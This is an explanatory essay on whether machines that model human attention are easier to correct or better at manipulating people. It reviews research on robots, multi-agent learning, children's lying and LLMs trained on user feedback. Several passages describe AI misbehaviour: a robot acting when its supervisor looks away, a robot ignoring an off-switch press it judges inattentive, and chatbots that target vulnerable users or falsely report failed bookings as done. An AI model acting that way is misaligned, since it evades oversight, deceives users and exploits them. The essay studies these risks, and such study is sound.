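If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should say no, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should say yes. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while running the older code without asking and asking only about the newer code is worth 1.75. So even an assistant that shares all the goals of a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without permission.

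If the user could also see which code the assistant had, asking every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss to someone who observes everything the assistant observes. This is a reason to want people and machines to attend to the same information, and the machine to know when they don't.

However, sharing only some of the information can reduce deference. In other examples, the assistant's best policy is to defer less often when the person is told more or when the two can exchange short messages. The extra information never worsens the best result they can achieve together, but the assistant may use it to work out when it no longer needs to ask. A robot that points out some of what it has noticed therefore won't necessarily give people more control.

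### Does a readable machine get better supervision?

A person who can tell what a machine is attending to may be able to predict what it will do and stop a mistake before it happens. Farrell and colleagues found that networks with an attention schema were easier for other networks to read. This would make them easier to oversee only if people could read them too, and if reading them led to better corrections.

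Wang and colleagues tested whether readable movement improves corrections. Some of their robots exaggerated their movements so that people could see early which hole the robot was heading for. Others took the shortest path, or set off towards the wrong hole. People were not significantly better at judging when to correct the readable robots, and there was no clear evidence that they stepped in earlier. Each combination of skill and movement had only ten participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Perhaps people could also wait until the robot had nearly reached a hole, which wouldn't work with a machine that acts quickly.

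A robot's gaze can fail as a signal if people don't know what it means. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a robot a sorting rule while it turned its head to show which bin it would have chosen. The researchers deliberately didn't explain the head movements, and the movements gave people a more accurate idea of what the robot had learned for only one of the rules. The students who taught Simon got more from its gaze, but Simon looked at the object they had just pointed to, which is easier to interpret than a guess about a bin.

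### Working out what a correction means

Someone who pushes a robot's arm to correct it usually changes more than the feature they care about. In 2018 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that robots should assume people correct one feature of a task at a time. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and its tests in full.

The robot scores each possible path by its features, such as how high it carries a cup and how far the cup tilts. Each feature has a weight, and the robot takes the path with the best total. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out the path they seem to want and adjusts the weights:

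new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose a woman pushes the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table. Her push changes the height feature by −0.3 and accidentally changes the tilt feature by 0.1. If the robot updates every weight, it infers that she wants the cup lower and tilted. She then has to correct the tilt, and may disturb the height again. If the robot updates only the weight for the feature that changed most, it learns about the height and leaves the tilt weight unchanged.

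Learning from pushes was clearly better than not learning from them. Ten people used a robot that learned from their pushes and another that gave way when pushed, then returned to its old path. They spent less time and effort correcting the one that learned, and rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other. They didn't find it any more predictable, though, and one participant thought a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

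Twelve other people compared updating one weight at a time with updating all of them at once. When the robot was carrying the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, it ended up closer to the right weights if it updated one at a time. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time preserved the angle better, but the robot learned the height less well. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, but people didn't spend less time or use less force correcting it. Losey and colleagues had told participants which method the robot was using, so they could adapt their pushes to it, but someone who doesn't know the method may correct two things at once.

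The size of a change is only a rough guide to what the person meant. If the woman wanted to straighten the cup but also pushed the arm down, the robot would learn about the wrong feature. Her gaze might help. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) found that people who demonstrate a task mostly look at the object they are moving or the one they are placing it next to. Using their gaze improved a program's estimate of what they wanted in a simple placement task. Gaze was particularly informative when a demonstration could have several meanings. The study used demonstrations, so it remains to be tested whether gaze helps as much when a person grabs a moving arm.

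Sometimes the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. If someone pushes its arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot represents only height and tilt, changing either weight will be a mistake. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot learn less from a correction that fitted none of its explanations. This limits the error, but the robot still doesn't learn about the cat. If it could follow the person's gaze to the cat, it could at least ask about it.

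### What the person failed to notice

A machine can also learn the wrong lesson from people's own behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain what people do, usually assuming that they see everything relevant. If a man drives over a patch of ice he didn't see, the method may conclude that he doesn't mind ice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer what a driver tends to overlook.

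In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. The probability of using a particular picture is proportional to

e^(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the picture + bias)

Suppose noticing a patch of ice on an empty road improves a driver's plan by 2 points. Including the ice adds one object, which subtracts 1 point, so the exponent rises by 1 and the driver is about 2.7 times as likely to include the ice as to leave it out. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, he will almost always leave it out. But if the ice is beside parked cars and noticing it is worth 40 points, he will still notice it, because the exponent is 40 − 1 − 10 = 29, well above 0. Banerjee and colleagues saw this pattern in a simple driving game, where a simulated driver with a bias of −10 drove over one patch of ice and avoided another.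 With a bias of −100, the driver went over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

Their program then inferred the biases from the driving. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated the biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well, but the bias about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers usually noticed the cars whatever their bias. A tendency to overlook something dangerous may therefore be hard to detect until it matters. The program also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, using 12 minutes of driving from each.

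To compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, the researchers generated 100 drives by a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice. They gave inverse reinforcement learning the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how randomly the driver acted and how much later rewards counted. Even its best imitation was noisier than the original driver and sometimes didn't reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the imitation crossed one and mostly avoided the other.

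This shows that a preference for ice can't always explain behaviour caused by a failure to see it. It doesn't show that the new method would interpret real people's behaviour better, because none of the tests used human behaviour. The researchers also looked for a scene in which the standard method would fail, and the drives came from the same model of attention that the new method assumes.

Their program was also given what the driver wanted from the start, whereas a correctable machine has to find that out. Suppose the driver is equally likely to mind ice or not to mind it, and overlooks it 30 per cent of the time. If he minds and sees the ice, he avoids it, and otherwise he drives over it. After he has driven over it, the probability that he doesn't mind is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or about 0.77. If an eye tracker shows that he never looked at the ice, that probability should return to 0.5.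 An agent that can see where people look could therefore avoid mistaking an oversight for a preference, although people can also look straight at something without noticing it.

### Attention without a motive

Knowing where people look gives a machine no reason to accept correction. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a cooperative robot defers to a person because it is uncertain about what the person wants and expects the person to choose well. Reading attention doesn't give a machine a cooperative aim or make it uncertain about what the person wants.

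Without the cooperative aim, a robot can use the same ability against its supervisor. Suppose it gets a reward of 2 for carrying out its plan, whether or not the plan is good for the person. If it lets a watching person decide, the person stops the plan 40 per cent of the time and the robot earns 1.2 on average. If it waits until the person looks away, it earns 2.

Better learning can weaken even a cooperative robot's reason to defer to people. If the robot learns enough from a person's gaze to raise its confidence in a plan from 0.6 to 0.99, its gain from waiting for permission falls from 1.2 to 0.03. It may also start to discount what people tell it. If it sees someone press the off switch while looking at a phone, it might conclude that the person hadn't understood the situation, and carry on.

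Designers could guard against this by making the robot obey a command to stop whether or not the person seemed to be paying attention, but count silence as consent only if the person had been watching. This would sometimes stop a good plan unnecessarily, but that is usually a minor problem compared with having a robot that decides which commands to take seriously. The rule would have to be fixed, because a robot that only maximised its estimate of what the person wanted would sometimes do better by breaking it.

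No study seems to have directly measured whether agents that model people's attention are easier to correct. The experiments by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues come closest, but they measured how much reward the robot earned, not whether it let people stop it or what it learned from being stopped. Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical agents with and without a model of the supervisor's attention, and giving some of each kind a reward that conflicts with what the supervisor wants. The supervisor would sometimes look away and sometimes press stop by mistake. Researchers could then record how often each agent obeyed, what it did while nobody was watching, and whether it repeated its mistakes after being stopped.

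## Whether reading attention makes children and machines better manipulators

In the stag hunt, an agent rewarded only for its own catch may gain by misleading its partner, while one rewarded for their combined catch does better to keep its word. This suggests that incentives may decide who becomes a manipulator, rather than skill at reading people. To test this, researchers need to vary each factor while holding the other constant.

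### Teaching children to lie

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) trained children to understand other people's thoughts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game used to test whether they would lie. A three-year-old hid a sweet under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were shut. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the sweet only by lying. A child who won ten sweets could keep a favourite sticker.

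The study continued with 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to six sessions of training in either theory of mind or reasoning about quantities. In one theory-of-mind exercise, children found that a pencil box didn't contain pencils, and had to say what someone else would think was in it. Afterwards, the children trained in theory of mind lied more often than the others, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

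Skill evidently matters when the incentive stays the same. But *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the control group also lied more as testing went on. Some children may have learned to lie just from losing sweets. Children never won anything by being honest in this game, and they may have seen fooling the other player as part of it. The trained children therefore wouldn't necessarily lie more to their parents or friends.

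Gao and colleagues gave similar training to nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie about a disappointing present. After four lessons on what story characters were thinking, the children were more likely than a control group to tell such a lie, though the effect had faded six months later. Each group had its own student teacher, so a difference between the teachers may explain part of the result.

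Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Theory of mind therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in lying (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Gao and colleagues note that the link was about as strong for kind lies as for selfish ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, also found that lying to help someone else win was related to understanding false beliefs. Theory of mind seems to help children tell whichever kind of lie they have a reason to tell. According to *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, four- and five-year-olds may predict that they will tell the truth but then lie when there is a tempting reward.

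Skill at reading people may also help older children hurt others. Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999), in *Social cognition and bullying*, tested how well 193 children aged seven to ten understood what characters in stories thought and felt. Ringleaders among the bullies scored higher than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. The psychologists Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge objected to describing bullies as socially skilled, partly because they considered choosing harmful goals a social failing in itself. Sutton and his colleagues replied that behaviour can be undesirable without being incompetent, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a skill. The study also can't establish that the skill came first, because leading a group may give a child practice at working out what others think.

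### Knowing when nobody is looking

To lie about the sweet, a child has to realise that the experimenter didn't see where it went, which requires tracking attention. Understanding that the experimenter can have a false belief about where it is is a further step.

In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested both abilities in 97 children three times over about eight months, starting when the children were nearly four. Children who better understood who had access to knowledge tended to lie more later. Their understanding of false beliefs did not predict later lying.

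According to *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, children's understanding of access to knowledge has predicted cheating, while their understanding of false beliefs has predicted lying. This makes sense because a child who peeks at a forbidden toy only needs to know that nobody is watching, whereas one who then denies it has to make someone believe something false. But the same review describes a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind cheated less in a guessing game.

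Chimpanzees can also use what they know about another's attention to get food. In 2006, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had eight chimpanzees compete for food with a human. From their first trials, the chimpanzees chose a route to the food that the human couldn't see, sometimes taking a detour. To do this, they only had to know what the human could see, not what the human believed. They may have needed even less, because a habit of keeping a barrier between themselves and a rival would look much the same. However, they had no time to learn such a habit during the experiment.

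The chimpanzees in Duguid's stag hunt never communicated before leaving the hare. An animal can apparently be good at avoiding a rival's attention without using shared attention to cooperate. Hiding doesn't require joint attention, because it works only if the other party doesn't notice.

### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for changing what others did. An agent's reward was

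r = αe + βc

where e is what it earns in the game, c is its influence on the others, and α and β set how much each counts. For a single partner, the influence is

c = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each action the partner might take, given what the agent actually did, and q is the average probability of that action over everything the agent might have done. Suppose the partner goes north with probability 0.9 if the agent goes north and 0.1 if it stays still, and the agent does each half the time. On average the partner goes north with probability 0.5. When the agent goes north, its influence is

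0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The influence would be 0 if the partner ignored the agent. A trap to the north would leave it at 0.37, because the formula doesn't measure whether the partner benefits.

The influence reward helped agents cooperate. Jaques and colleagues tested it in two games in which agents collected apples and each could gain in the short term by harming the group. Groups trained with the reward collected more in total. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movements that there was an apple beyond their own view.

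Jaques and colleagues caution that agents could also influence one another in non-cooperative ways. They think influence through messages avoids this problem, because a listener can ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, agents that responded more to messages did earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But these correlations compare training runs with different settings, and good settings could have improved both communication and earnings.

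The argument also depends on listeners continuing to learn, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent misled a team that was no longer learning. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might benefit from lying when agents meet only once.

### Exploiting a partner that learns

An agent that adapts to its partner can be easier to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

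They play many rounds. Ben always defects after Ana has defected, and cooperates 60 per cent of the time after she has cooperated. If Ana keeps defecting, she gets about 1 per round. If she keeps cooperating, she gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so she learns to cooperate. Ben then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Game theorists call this extortion, and it works on Ana because she adapts. If she kept defecting anyway, Ben would also get only about 1.

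Earlier researchers built agents that could influence how a partner learned, but they usually had to make assumptions about the partner's learning method or give one agent a slower learning schedule than the other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, needed neither. Their agents worked out how a partner was playing from its moves during a 100-round game and adapted as they played.

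The researchers trained an agent against many simple strategies, so that it learned to find the best response to each. They then stopped its training, although it could still adapt within a game. A new agent that trained only against this one learned to extort it. When two extorting agents played each other, however, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training made both more cooperative.

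Agents also learned to cooperate without these separate stages if they played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies chosen at random. They had to infer which kind of partner they had. Agents that were told which kind they had, or that played only against another learner, ended up defecting.

All these agents had the same incentive to raise their own score, so incentives alone can't explain why some extorted their partners while others cooperated or defected. The result depended on what they and their partners had learned to do. Agents that can exploit each other may settle on cooperation, but an agent has less reason to cooperate with a partner that can't exploit it in return.

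A person talking to a chatbot may be in a similar position to the agent that had stopped training. She adapts during the conversation, while a company can retrain the chatbot on thousands of conversations with people like her. But she has options the agent lacked, such as leaving or asking a friend for advice.

An exploiter doesn't even have to read its victims, since Long's wolves scored more against the sheep by inferring only each other's attention.

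### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how far a machine can steer people once it has learned to predict them. They trained a network to predict people's choices in simple games, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards particular choices. Finally, they had the adversary play with real people.

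In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes got a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 smileys to each square, but could choose when. It tended to put them on the target square when the person was likely to pick it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick that one. The 157 players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time.

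Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on a standard learning program instead of people. The table shows the share of simulated choices that went to the target square.

| | Steering simulated people | Steering the learning program |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary trained on people** | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| **Adversary trained on the program** | 58.1% | 73.4% |

Both adversaries had the same goal, but each was much better at steering the kind of player it had learned to predict. Most of the difference between strong steering and hardly any came from having learned how that kind of player behaves.

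In another game, Dezfouli and colleagues changed the adversary's goal but not its knowledge. In each of ten rounds, a person got 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. If someone invested 10 units, for example, the adversary received 30 and could return 10, which left each player with 20.

The researchers used the same model of people to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to equalize the two players' total earnings. The greedy adversary paid back a lot at first to win people's trust, then sharply reduced its payments and returned nothing in the last round. The fair one paid back more, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller.

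This is good evidence that incentives determine how a machine uses its knowledge of people. But the fair adversary also steered people by making generous early payments to get them to invest more. Whether that was manipulation is debatable, because people could see what it paid back but not why.

A third game came closest to testing the use of attention. People had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

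The adversary did this without any information about the player. An adversary that could see the player's eyes wander might time its actions better. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) introduces another attack based on timing, which exploits how people make decisions in sequence.

### One layout, two uses

A designer can also steer people by changing what they look at. In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff (2025) had 88 adults each play 192 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger in another room. The payoffs changed from round to round, and players didn't learn each other's choices until the end. The screen showed both players' payoffs in a grid, and the researchers varied the order of its rows and columns.

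People cooperated in 25 per cent of rounds when the row for the other player's cooperation was at the bottom and in 22 per cent when it was at the top. Lugrin and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more when a display draws their attention to the other player's payoffs.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People looked longer at the other player's payoffs when the column for their own cooperation was on the left, but the clear difference in cooperation came from the order of the rows. People whose gaze changed more with the columns tended to show a larger increase in cooperation (correlation 0.27). The researchers had not predicted how the layout would affect choices, but the effect of the rows appeared again among the partners, who played in a brain scanner.

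Even a small effect like this could help players cooperate or help one exploit the other. Suppose both players get 30 if they cooperate and 20 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 10. If the layout leads both players to cooperate instead of defecting, each gains 10. If it leads only Ana to cooperate and her partner still defects, she loses 10 and her partner gains 20. A company whose program played against her could use the same layout to take more of her money, and she would have no obvious reason to suspect that the order of the rows affected her choice.

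### Chatbots that choose their targets

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Some of these users, for example, said they were tempted to take drugs and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the rest sensible advice.

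A simplified calculation shows why its ability to tell users apart mattered. Suppose approval scores 1 and anything else 0. The susceptible 2 per cent approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of sensible advice. A chatbot that can't tell them apart averages 0.98 by always giving sensible advice and 0.02 by always giving encouragement, so it learns to give sensible advice. One that can tell them apart averages 1 by encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else sensible advice. If it recognises all the susceptible users but mistakes some others for them, targeting still scores higher than always giving sensible advice if it misidentifies fewer than one in 49 of the others (0.02 / 0.98).

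Whether a system manipulates people depends on its skill as well as its incentives. The same reward can favour good advice from a chatbot with little information about its users and manipulation from one with more. Williams and colleagues make a related point about paid raters, who are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them.

Safeguards sometimes made the manipulation subtler. In another set of conversations, the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, but users couldn't see this, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced harmful behaviour in the conversations about temptation, but improved the chatbot's scores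 on standard tests.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would approve of. The chatbot had no information about the users' attention and picked its targets from cues in the text, such as a description of someone as easily convinced. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that learns what a person likes can also learn which arguments and emotional appeals will work on them.

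El and Zou argue in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) that language models can become misaligned when they compete for an audience. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) separates manipulation that changes what users believe from manipulation that keeps them engaged or steers their decisions. *CogManip* (2026) tests for manipulative behaviour over conversations of several turns.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measures a model's propensity to manipulate (how much it uses manipulative tactics) separately from its efficacy (how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour). A model may be able to manipulate people but seldom try, or try often and fail. Incentives should mainly affect propensity and skill should mainly affect efficacy,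 but if manipulation is rewarded only when a model can pick its targets, more skill could raise both. Researchers could test what reading attention adds by letting the same model see where some people were looking but not others, then comparing both measures between the two groups.
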